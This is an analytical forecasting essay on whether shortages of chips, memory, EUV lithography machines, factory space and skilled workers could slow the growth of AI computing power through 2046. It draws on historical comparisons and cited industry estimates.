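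The participants also estimated the risk of nuclear war in the 25 years from 1997. The nuclear experts' estimates averaged 11 percent and the others' 18 percent. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a single war would have reversed the ranking. Likewise, forecasters who think a war over Taiwan is unlikely will score better as long as there isn't one, but one war could reverse that.

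### Whether splitting the question helps

Experiments show that splitting a hard question into easier ones can make estimates worse. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten quantities to estimate, such as the world's annual wheat harvest in bushels. They randomly assigned each person either to guess the quantity outright or to estimate several parts and multiply them. They scored each answer by its error ratio, the factor by which it was too high or too low, so a perfect answer scored 1.

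Six of the quantities were in the millions or billions, and people disagreed widely about them. Splitting helped with five of the six. The typical error for American car accidents fell from a factor of 93 to 1.9, and for wheat from 46 to 7. For the circulation of the magazine *TV Guide*, it rose from 8 to 11. Dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is large. The paper reports a roughly 20-fold improvement because it subtracts the ratios instead.

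Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The typical error for annual immigration from Argentina to the United States rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people were at least as unsure about the parts of that problem as about the total, and that the errors in the parts did not cancel out. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high.

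These experiments tested quantities that someone could look up, not probabilities of future events. Splitting helped with huge, unfamiliar quantities. The number of H100-equivalents that factories could make in 2040 is one of these, so it makes sense to estimate it from wafers, chips per wafer and computing power per chip. The probability of a slowdown lies between 0 and 1, and people have at least some feel for it. Splitting it is worthwhile only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and multiplying many conditional probabilities adds errors of its own. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) covers a method in which the forecaster makes an estimate for each of several scenarios and weights it by the scenario's probability. It treats the number of scenarios as a choice that affects precision. A cautious forecaster will write down a hunch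 before splitting the question, then look into any large gap between the two answers.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. It gives a forecaster a starting point that does not depend on this month's news, but choosing the reference class, the group of events that count as similar, is difficult. In Tetlock's nuclear questions, for example, two of the 21 candidates on the 1997 list, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of nearly 10 percent. Among the world's roughly 200 countries, the rate would be about 1 percent. The first rate is a better starting point for Iran and the second for Iceland, but deciding which countries belong on the shorter list takes judgment.

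AI's own record is too short to help much. It suggests that shortages are common, but the boom has barely lasted long enough to contain a single three-year slowdown, so comparisons have to come from other industries and earlier decades.

The chip shortage of 2020–2022 began after carmakers, expecting a slump, cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic. When sales recovered, manufacturers had already given the capacity to other customers. CNAS describes cars worth tens of thousands of dollars left unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, and cites an estimate that the industry lost $210 billion in 2021. Double orders then led manufacturers to build too much. Anyone who starts from this case will expect an AI chip shortage to last two or three years and then turn into a surplus, which would count as a shortage but probably not as a slowdown. However, carmakers wanted to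 return to their old level of production, while AI developers have been trying to triple their compute every year. A factory that would have ended the earlier shortage for good might therefore satisfy AI developers for only a few months.

**Boom and bust in memory chips.** Memory makers have gone through cycles of glut and shortage many times. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of unsold stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, and by 2025 DRAM was running short. If the pattern holds, the present shortage will end in another glut. A rally in memory companies' shares stalled in July as investors began to worry about this, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026).

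Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights disagrees. He told a seminar at South Korea's parliament in September that the shortage would last far longer than the few quarters some people expect, according to the Korean news report *AI가 바꾼 공식* (박지은, 2026). He pointed out that AI companies are starting to make money, which should keep demand up. CNAS adds that gains in how much data fits on each wafer have stalled over the past decade, so memory makers now need more factories to raise output. These are good reasons to expect a longer cycle than usual, but they do not show that the cycle has ended. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four new memory fabs in southwestern Korea, and earlier gluts began with similarly optimistic construction.

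**The Simon–Ehrlich wager.** In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if $1,000 worth of them cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07. Economists often cite the bet as evidence that high prices relieve scarcity, because producers open more mines and buyers find substitutes.

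The Simon–Ehrlich bet is weaker evidence about chips than its fame suggests. It covers a single decade, and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods in the twentieth century. The five metals also had many producers and, in most uses, some substitute, whereas EUV machines have one maker and no substitute. The importance of time does carry over to chips, since twenty years of high prices might even bring in new competitors.

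**Failed predictions of the end of Moore's law.** Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers have worried about its end for decades. In *The End of More*, Blank (2018) declared it over when GlobalFoundries, one of three companies making the most advanced chips for other firms, gave up on its 7-nanometer process. TSMC has since moved to 3 and then 2 nanometers. But Blank was right that GlobalFoundries' decision left only two such companies at the leading edge. This concentration is a large part of today's supply risk.

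Constantin made a more detailed argument in *The Transistor Cliff*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. In one of her scenarios, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) grows so slowly that the compute used in the largest training runs can grow at most threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. She described this as "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, though a product name is a poor measure of compute. The argument has a more serious gap, which is that each additional AI chip comes with its own memory, so a developer who buys more chips also gets more bandwidth. CNAS reports that the total bandwidth of HBM has grown more than fourfold a year. Constantin did list better memory and more efficient training as possible ways to avoid the limit. Her other forecast, that transistors will stop shrinking by about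 2030, has yet to be settled.

*Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* sensibly argues that past false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence when the next one comes, though the law will end at some point. In one sense it already has, since Constantin cites industry figures showing that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. AI compute still grew enormously after that because companies bought more chips and designed them better for AI. If transistors stopped shrinking, that alone would not stop growth, but the industry would depend more on building factories.

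All four comparisons support a low starting probability for a slowdown, and a lower one for a halt, because producers usually found a way around the shortage or technical limit within a few years. They deserve less weight than four cases normally would, because in none of them did demand triple every year. A forecaster who starts at 10 percent based on this history could reasonably raise that estimate if factories still can't keep up with demand after a decade of building.

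## How fast chip production can grow to the early 2030s

Other industries' history suggests how shortages tend to end, but the number of AI chips the world can make in 2030 depends mostly on factories and machines that companies have already ordered or announced. Supply over the next four or five years is therefore easier to forecast than anything else in the question. An identity splits it into parts that a forecaster can estimate one at a time:

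new compute per year = wafers × share going to AI × chips per wafer × performance per chip

"Wafers" means advanced logic wafers, and "chips per wafer" counts only working chips. Each chip also needs memory and packaging, so whichever of the three inputs is scarcest limits total chip production.

Epoch AI estimates that factories produced 3.2–3.5 million advanced logic wafers for 2025's chips, and that the four big American designers used about 12 percent of them, or roughly 400,000. The world's stock of AI compute grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, so the last two terms of the identity together come to about 33 H100-equivalents per wafer. This figure is rough because the stock includes Chinese chips and the wafer count includes chips that were still in inventory.

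Since the terms multiply, so do their growth factors. Suppose that wafer output grows 20 percent a year and better designs get 30 percent more computing power from each wafer every year. If AI's share of wafers stays constant, new compute grows 56 percent a year. For new compute to triple every year, AI's share would have to grow 1.92-fold annually, from 12 percent in 2025 to 85 percent in 2028 and more than 100 percent in 2029. New compute can triple annually for a few years while AI companies take capacity from other buyers, but after that it can grow only as fast as wafer output and chip designs allow.

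### What phones and computers can still give up

In 2025, almost all the room for this kind of growth was in logic, because the four designers already used nearly all of the world's packaging and HBM.

TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the scarcest input during 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. It expected the supply of logic chips to tighten next, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, where they compete for capacity with the newest phone and computer processors.

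AI companies may already have taken much of the logic chip capacity that other buyers could give up. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that phone and computer makers had no more capacity to give up. His interviewer cited the firm's estimate that Nvidia alone would take about 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers by 2027. If that is right, the share of these wafers going to AI can grow by less than half after 2027, even if AI takes all of them.

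Patel's own figures imply that AI companies could get more memory than his argument suggests. He put consumer devices at more than half of memory demand, and he expected high prices to cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. At the new prices, the memory in an iPhone would cost Apple about $150, up from about $50. As phone sales fell, AI companies could take the memory wafers that phone makers no longer needed. Halving phone sales would free less than half of the memory used in phones, though, because buyers of cheap phones drop out first and those phones contain less memory.

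AI companies could also try using less scarce inputs. For example, ordinary DRAM would yield three to four times as many gigabytes per wafer as HBM, but it transfers data much more slowly. An HBM4 stack, the kind Rubin uses, moves about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the chip's edge moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

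Older factories are a more promising source of extra chips. TSMC's 7-nanometer lines made Nvidia's A100, which performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as a Blackwell chip, and Patel's interviewer suggested using those lines for AI chips again. Patel replied that this comparison understates Blackwell's advantage. He said Blackwell outperforms the earlier Hopper generation about 20-fold when serving large models quickly, far more than the difference in arithmetic speed, because data moves faster within and between the newer chips.

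But Hopper and Blackwell use essentially the same manufacturing process, so much of that gain must have come from chip design, memory and networking. Patel conceded that designers could apply some of those improvements to 7-nanometer chips, and thought developers might do so if they became desperate enough for compute. His example also weakens the case for a hard limit, because the last term of the identity can grow considerably without a better factory process. H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, so they leave out part of this growth.

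### The limit set by EUV machines

Patel expects ASML's output of EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He starts with how many times EUV machines have to expose wafers to make enough Rubin chips to use a gigawatt of data center power. Those chips require about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometer process and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3-nanometer wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, so those wafers need 1.1 million, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

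He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

exposures per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 machines already in use and expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. The total would reach about 700 at the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if factories used the machines for nothing else.

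This sounds like a great deal, and Sam Altman's stated aim of adding a gigawatt a week would take only about a quarter of it. The rate of growth is less impressive. Patel puts new data center capacity in the United States at about 20 gigawatts in 2026, so 200 gigawatts in 2030 would be a tenfold rise in four years:

(200 / 20)<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 1.78

Power capacity added each year would grow 1.78-fold annually. Counting other countries would raise the starting point and lower the growth rate, for example to 1.61-fold if the whole world added 30 gigawatts in 2026. Compute can grow faster than power because chips are becoming more efficient. An August 2024 study by Epoch AI found that the operations per second AI chips perform per watt had grown about 1.28-fold a year since 2010. If this continues, under the ceiling, new compute could grow by up to about 2.3-fold a year from the American starting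 point, or 2.1-fold from the worldwide one.

Most of that growth would come from taking capacity away from other buyers. On Patel's figures, about 275 machines could support 79 gigawatts a year, so 20 gigawatts would use about a quarter of their time. Using all of their time for AI would increase output fourfold, while going from 275 machines to 700 would increase it only 2.5-fold. The fourfold increase can happen only once, and it would leave no advanced chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

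Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is reasonable for old machines doing demanding work but probably too low for new ones. In the trade magazine Bits&Chips, Paul van Gerven gives ratings of more than 220 an hour for ASML's NXE:3800E and 160 for the model before it, both at a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimeter. Machines slow down when a layer needs more light. ASML's product page for an older model, *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*, lists 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 and 135 at a dose of 30. If the time per wafer keeps rising with dose at the same rate, that model would manage about 83 an hour at a dose of 60. The NXE:3800E should manage at least 110 at that dose, even if doubling the light doubled the whole time spent on each wafer.

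He said he left out future improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple, but they could be large. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026) cites a Reuters report that ASML expects its machines to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, 50 percent more than now. If every machine ran that much faster, the ceiling would rise from 200 to 300 gigawatts, but only new and upgraded machines will have the stronger light source that allows this speed.

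Two other assumptions are slightly generous. Patel assumes 90 percent uptime, but AnandTech reported that ASML's machines averaged about 75 percent around 2019, or 85 percent for customers who put off upgrades. At 75 percent, the ceiling would drop to about 170 gigawatts. Also, a machine delivered in late 2030 makes no chips that year, because ASML takes each machine apart for shipping and engineers spend months reassembling and testing it.

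### What ASML plans to build

ASML has already announced a faster expansion than Patel assumed. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 of its standard EUV machines. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was studying another 30 percent increase for 2028. These increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, a level Patel did not expect until about 2030. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company intended to do this without adding clean rooms. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML was looking for ways to exceed these plans.

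Patel doubted that ASML could build machines much faster even if it tried. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German company Zeiss, where he guessed that fewer than a thousand specialists make them. The light source comes from San Diego and another main part from Connecticut, each with its own chain of suppliers. Money is hardly the obstacle, since the 3.5 machines needed to make chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion.

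A faster expansion would also take a long time to matter, because new machines join a large existing stock. If ASML raised its output by 30 percent a year until 2030, it would make about 186 machines that year, nearly twice as many as Patel expected. The total in use would then be about 860 instead of 700. If all of them were used to make AI chips, new compute could grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold.

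The share of machine time that goes to AI makes a bigger difference. The energy-data company Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25 percent of all EUV exposures in 2025 and expects the share to reach only about 30 percent by 2030. The table shows how the growth rate depends on this share. It assumes that growth starts from 20 gigawatts in 2026 and that computing power per watt keeps improving 1.28-fold a year.

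| Assumption for 2030 | Machines | Share for AI | New AI chips, gigawatts | Annual growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's ceiling | 700 | 100% | 200 | 2.3-fold |
| Half of machine time for AI | 700 | 50% | 100 | 1.9-fold |
| Enverus's share | 700 | 30% | 60 | 1.7-fold |
| ASML keeps growing 30% a year | 860 | 50% | 123 | 2.0-fold |
| Every machine 50% faster | 700 | 50% | 150 | 2.1-fold |

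Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, faster than any rate in the table. Only the lowest of these rates is below 1.73-fold a year, the threshold for a slowdown, and even that rate would not cause one immediately. The threshold applies to the total stock of compute, which keeps growing faster than annual output for some years after a boom. If output grew 1.7-fold a year from 2027, the stock would still grow about 5.8-fold in the three years to the end of 2030, above the three-year threshold of 5.2-fold. Its growth would first fall below that threshold in the three years to the end of 2032.

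Enverus forecasts far fewer chips than its share of exposures would imply on Patel's figures. It expects factories to make 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, within a range of 18 to 35. This is hard to reconcile with recent output. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Even at half that per H100-equivalent, the compute added in 2025 would need about 11 gigawatts. At recent growth rates, annual additions would pass 25 gigawatts in 2027. Enverus may be counting only the power the chips themselves draw, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all.

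Factory space could also limit chip production before the supply of ASML's machines does. At 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, Patel's 200 gigawatts would take about 12 million wafers a year. The world made 3.2–3.5 million for the chips of 2025. Output would have to grow by nearly 30 percent a year for five years, with every wafer going to AI. If it grew by 20 percent a year, there would be enough wafers for about 137 gigawatts.

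TSMC's past growth was far slower. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the company increased its capital spending by 15 percent a year and its wafer capacity by 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. From that relationship, it estimated that capacity could grow by 27 percent a year if spending grew by 50 percent a year. TSMC spent about $40 billion in 2025, according to figures cited in Patel's interview, and planned to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, which meets the 50 percent condition for one year. Spending would have to keep growing at that rate until about 2028 for the new factories to be running by 2030.

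### How an earlier projection has fared

In 2024, before most of the boom had happened, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be in 2030. Its median estimate was that chip supply would allow one developer to assemble 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. With 100 million, the developer could perform a run of 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, tens of thousands of times larger than the one that produced GPT-4.

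The projection multiplied much the same terms as the identity above. Epoch AI assumed that factories were making 100,000 to 330,000 advanced wafers a month and that this would rise by 5 to 20 percent a year. About a fifth of the wafers would go to data center GPUs. It expected the number of GPU dies to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, roughly in line with growth in packaging and HBM. One developer would own 10 to 40 percent of the chips and use about 80 percent of those for training.

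We can compare this with actual output by converting it into a world total. A developer that had a quarter of the world's chips and put 80 percent of them into one run would be using a fifth of the total. At that share, the median corresponds to about 500 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the range is 100 million to 2 billion. The stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million.

From the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, the stock would have to grow 1.9-fold a year to reach the median, 1.4-fold to reach the bottom of the range, and 2.5-fold to reach the top. In 2025 the stock tripled, and Epoch AI found that the amount installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. Both rates are well above the growth needed to reach the median.

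The supply of AI computing power has grown faster than expected, partly because packaging capacity expanded faster than planned. In 2024 TSMC was planning to increase its packaging capacity by 60 percent a year, but it grew about 2.6-fold that year and 1.9-fold in 2025. Better chips also contributed. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, some 65 percent more than in the second quarter, while the total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Forecasters had expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

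Chip production could be ahead of the projected path in 2026 and still not exceed the median in 2030. Epoch AI's main scenario did not include AI chips taking over TSMC's most advanced processes, but the study considered this plausible and calculated that using all of that capacity for AI could raise the total tenfold. Nvidia's expected share of 3-nanometer wafers suggests that this shift has begun. Some of the extra output so far has therefore probably come from reallocating existing capacity, a gain that cannot be repeated in 2029.

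### Why the factories were late

The memory makers invested little in 2023 and 2024 because they were losing money. Prices were so low in 2023 that, according to Patel, the companies stopped building new fabs for three or four years.

He also described how slowly they changed course. In 2024 his firm was already arguing that AI models which reason at length would need far more memory, because a model stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed and produced so far. Memory prices took about a year to reflect this. The manufacturers then took another three to six months to begin building, and a fab takes two years, so the first large additions will arrive in late 2027 or 2028. The whole delay from the first good evidence of demand to new output is about four years, so forecasters who count only construction time will underestimate it by more than a year.

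TSMC was also cautious about which customers got new capacity. Patel said it prefers to supply steady businesses before fast-growing ones, so Amazon finds it easier to get wafers for its ordinary server processors than for its AI chips. Nvidia got more capacity than its rivals by ordering earlier and accepting contracts it could not cancel. When Google asked for a large increase in late 2025, TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

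Caution also builds up along the supply chain. Patel says that AI developers ask for a certain amount of compute, Nvidia plans for a little less, and the companies that supply Nvidia's suppliers plan for less again, in some cases half. He blames a failure to take AI seriously. Another explanation is that the suppliers had often heard confident predictions of demand before, and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, sells such predictions. A memory maker that had built fabs in 2023 despite its losses would be very rich now, but it could not have known that its customers would have the money to buy its chips.

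Customers have started to take over some of this risk. Epoch AI reports that large buyers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them. Patel said Nvidia had $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. Manufacturers risk less in a slump if customers have paid in advance, so they should start the next round of building sooner after demand rises. But the offers depend on AI companies' ability to raise the money, and could disappear quickly if investors lost confidence.

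### When memory will stop being the scarcest input

Forecasts for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have changed a lot in two years. Epoch AI's 2024 study cited one analyst firm's forecast that HBM production would grow 45 percent a year from 2023 to 2028, and SK Hynix's forecast that demand would grow 60 percent a year. By Micron's estimates, the HBM market nearly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though some of the increase came from higher prices and a shift to higher-value products. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

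In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. The construction schedule fits that date better than 2030, the date the head of SK Hynix mentioned. Until late 2027 the manufacturers will have little clean-room space for new machines, so Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chip, and Samsung and SK Hynix are getting more out of their existing sites. Once the new fabs open, memory output can rise quickly for a year or two.

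After that, memory makers will need more EUV machines and will compete with TSMC for them. A new design called 3D DRAM could ease this by stacking memory cells vertically, so that each exposure produces many more bits. Manufacturers plan to introduce it late this decade or early in the next. They would have to refit their factories extensively, so it is unlikely to add much before 2031. Patel also thinks a simple replacement for EUV is very unlikely to appear by 2030. He expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to be making them in large numbers.

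Memory could plausibly limit output through 2027, followed by factory space and EUV machines for the rest of the decade. Each time the bottleneck changes, production grows quickly for a short period, as it did when packaging expanded in 2025. A forecast based on one input would miss both these bursts and the next limit.

### Slower growth and a full stop

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects the sharpest slowdown. It draws on an April 2025 estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that global AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030, but considers this too high, mainly because of limits on EUV machines. It estimates that AI compute used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold, and expects growth to slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

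That forecast implies a slowdown. If annual growth falls in a straight line from 2.2-fold in 2026 to 1.25-fold in 2031, compute will grow about threefold in the three years from 2029 to 2031, well short of 5.2-fold. If the forecast is in gigawatts, more efficient chips would delay the slowdown by about a year. Chips would be the main cause of the slowdown in either case.

The drop to 1.25 is steep but not absurd. If AI already had all the machine time it could get, adding 110 EUV machines to a stock of 700 would raise output by only 16 percent. With computing power per watt still improving 1.28-fold a year, new compute would grow about 1.5-fold. Growth would stay above 1.73 only if chip designers improved their products faster than they have since 2010, or if ASML sped up its machines as planned and kept expanding. ASML's latest announcements make the second more likely than it seemed in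 March.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 predicts that nothing will block further growth in compute before 2030. Industry executives sound far more worried. In October ASML warned that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, even as it reported record quarterly sales of about €11.7 billion, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026). The two views are compatible because ASML is comparing its output with its customers' orders, and it can leave orders unfilled while making 69 percent more machines in 2028 than in 2026. Even at the lowest growth rate in the table, factories would make about eight times as much new compute in 2030 as in 2026.

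So chip production could well fall short of demand for several years without causing a slowdown as defined here. Barring a war or similar shock, a slowdown completed before the end of 2030 looks unlikely, because it would have to begin by 2028, when new memory fabs are opening and ASML's output is still rising. The risk is higher in the early 2030s, because by then AI companies may have taken most of the advanced capacity that other buyers can spare. Further growth will depend on factories that manufacturers have to start building by about 2028, before they know whether there will be demand for the chips.

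## How far chip production could grow by 2046

The chip industry has time for several rounds of factory building before the end of 2046, so today's shortages of memory, factory space and EUV machines are weak evidence about the 2040s. Companies can overcome some limits with enough time and money, but the training of skilled people and the growth of specialised suppliers are harder to speed up, and physical limits are fixed.

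Chip output in 2046 depends more on how long growth continues than on its current rate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. At that rate, output would grow 64-fold in five years and about 17-million-fold in twenty. The paper uses several scenarios that differ in how long the trends in production and price continue.

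### How much growth would prevent a slowdown

To stay at the slowdown threshold, AI compute has to grow about 1.73-fold a year. Over twenty years that comes to:

(√3)<sup>20</sup> = 3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59,000

If better designs get 30 percent more computing power from each wafer every year, they contribute a factor of about 190 over twenty years. The remaining factor of about 310 has to come from using more wafers for AI. Raising AI's share of advanced logic wafers from 12 to 60 percent would supply a factor of five. World output of these wafers would then have to grow about 60-fold, from 3.2–3.5 million a year to roughly 200 million, or 23 percent a year.

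This estimate is a minimum, because output could average 23 percent growth and still have three slow years. It also depends heavily on chip design. If the improvement per wafer slowed to 10 percent a year, wafer output would have to grow by 45 percent a year.

### What time and money can fix

TSMC's C.C. Wei said in June 2026 that the company's two Arizona sites should cover its land needs there through the mid-2030s, according to Quartz (2026). Building quickly is expensive, though. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the stock of AI compute can grow by roughly 50 percent a year before speed adds much to the cost. The extra cost then rises with the fourth power of the pace, so expanding twice as fast multiplies it by 16. For ordinary buildings and machinery, the model uses the square, so doubling the pace multiplies the extra cost by four. These settings are judgments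 rather than measurements, but they allow growth well above 23 percent before the extra cost becomes large.

Very large orders need more than new fabs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that an order of about 100,000 chips takes months to years to fill and an order of about ten million takes three to five years, because TSMC has to build new fabs. For a billion, the world would first have to train more engineers and technicians and build more power plants, toolmaking factories and construction firms. The estimate for ten million now looks too long, since the stock of AI compute grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. Part of that growth came from better chips, which each count as more than one H100, and from capacity that AI companies took from other buyers. Neither source of growth would get the industry to a billion chips a year without a much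 larger supply chain.

Growth also depends on continued investment. An article in Fortune (2025) argues that AI has delayed a reckoning for chipmakers, whose new technologies bring smaller improvements at rising cost. If spending on AI no longer covered those costs, investment in advanced fabs would be hard to sustain. That would reduce chip production, but it would not count as a chip-limited slowdown unless demand later recovered and there were too few fabs to meet it.

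### People

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that a shortage of skilled workers will limit how fast AI chip manufacturing can expand. They find that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide more than 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034, but they still consider a significant expansion plausible.

This limit of 10<sup>36</sup> operations is very high. An H100 running at its theoretical speed performs about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year, so reaching the limit in one year would take 16 trillion of them. If the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents kept tripling every year until the end of 2034, the chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> operations in that time, about 2 percent of the limit. To reach the limit, the stock would have to grow about 4.8-fold every year. The finding is evidence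 against explosive growth in chip production within a decade, but it does not imply a slowdown.

Reports of hiring problems suggest that a shortage of workers could still limit chip production at much lower rates of growth. Wei has called talent the biggest constraint on Taiwan's chip sector, according to Invezz's *TSMC's AI chip empire has a hidden weakness and it isn't water* (2026). The Irish Times' *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (2024) reports that the American industry could be short of as many as 146,000 workers by 2029, and South Korea's short of 56,000 by 2031. By July 2026 the estimated American gap was 157,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea also have shrinking populations.

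These gaps measure the number of workers against companies' plans, so they do not show how fast the workforce could grow if wages rose. Higher wages would not quickly give new workers experience, however. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that fabs often lack people with competence in a specific job, not just people with degrees. Workers learn much of this on the job, and countries with few fabs have few places for them to do so.

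At today's output per worker, making 60 times as many wafers would take 60 times as many workers, which is hard to imagine within twenty years. If the workforce grew by 5 percent a year, it would be about 2.7 times as large by 2046. Output per worker would then have to rise more than 20-fold, or about 17 percent a year, mostly through automation.

### How much room physics leaves

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much growth is physically possible, ignoring human limits. It measures this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

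For chip production, the limit is the energy available to run the chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3 percent of the world's electricity. Their share could rise 100-fold, to 10–30 percent, and solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold:

100 × 3,000 = 300,000

This is a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add about nine more.

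Better chips could also perform more operations with the same energy. Forethought uses an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency could improve about 200-fold with the current kind of technology. Its higher estimate comes from Landauer's limit, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A joule of energy can erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses eight bits, and Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. At ten bits per operation, the limit is 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, compared with about 10<sup>13</sup> today:

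(3 × 10<sup>19</sup>) / 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>6</sup>

That leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. Reversible computing, which would avoid erasing bits, might go further.

So physics allows the 59,000-fold growth that would prevent a slowdown. But even if chips became 200 times more efficient, AI would need about 300 times as much electricity as it used when Forethought made its estimate, or 30 to 90 percent of all the electricity the world generated at the time. If electricity ran short first, power rather than chip supply would limit AI, so a forecaster who expects this should lower the probability of a slowdown caused by chips.

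### After transistors stop shrinking

Efficiency and output per wafer have both improved largely because transistors became smaller. Constantin expected the shrinking to end by about 2030, for two physical reasons. First, a smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and once that energy is close to the energy of random heat motion, the transistor turns on and off by itself. Second, a 2015 estimate puts the smallest workable gate, the part that controls the current, at 4 to 5 nanometers. TSMC's 2-nanometer process has not passed this limit; process names no longer describe the size of any part.

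The other problem is that light cannot print a sharp pattern with features much smaller than its wavelength. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they knock electrons loose in the material, which blurs the pattern. When Constantin wrote, the smallest features anyone had printed with X-rays were 30 nanometers across, larger than the smallest that ultraviolet light could print.

Other ways to improve chips remain. Constantin estimated that stacking transistors in layers and packaging chips more tightly could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, and perhaps tenfold again in the 2030s. Chips built for a single purpose could be up to ten times faster. Google's third-generation TPU, for example, performed two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100 despite using an older manufacturing process. Switches that are not transistors might bring a 5- to 1,000-fold improvement,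 or might never work. Optical switches are very fast, but the channels that carry the light are hundreds of nanometers wide. Memristors, whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them, can be as small as about one nanometer in the lab, but no one has shown that they can replace transistors at scale.

Multiplying the first two estimates gives a factor of 1,000, well above the 190 that chips need to contribute. This is probably too optimistic. Designers have already used up part of the gain from specialising chips for AI. Stacking puts more transistors on each chip, but factories generally have to print each layer of logic separately, so it saves much less EUV time than shrinking did. The end of shrinking could therefore easily push the improvement per wafer below 30 percent a year.

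### Would advanced AI speed up chip-making?

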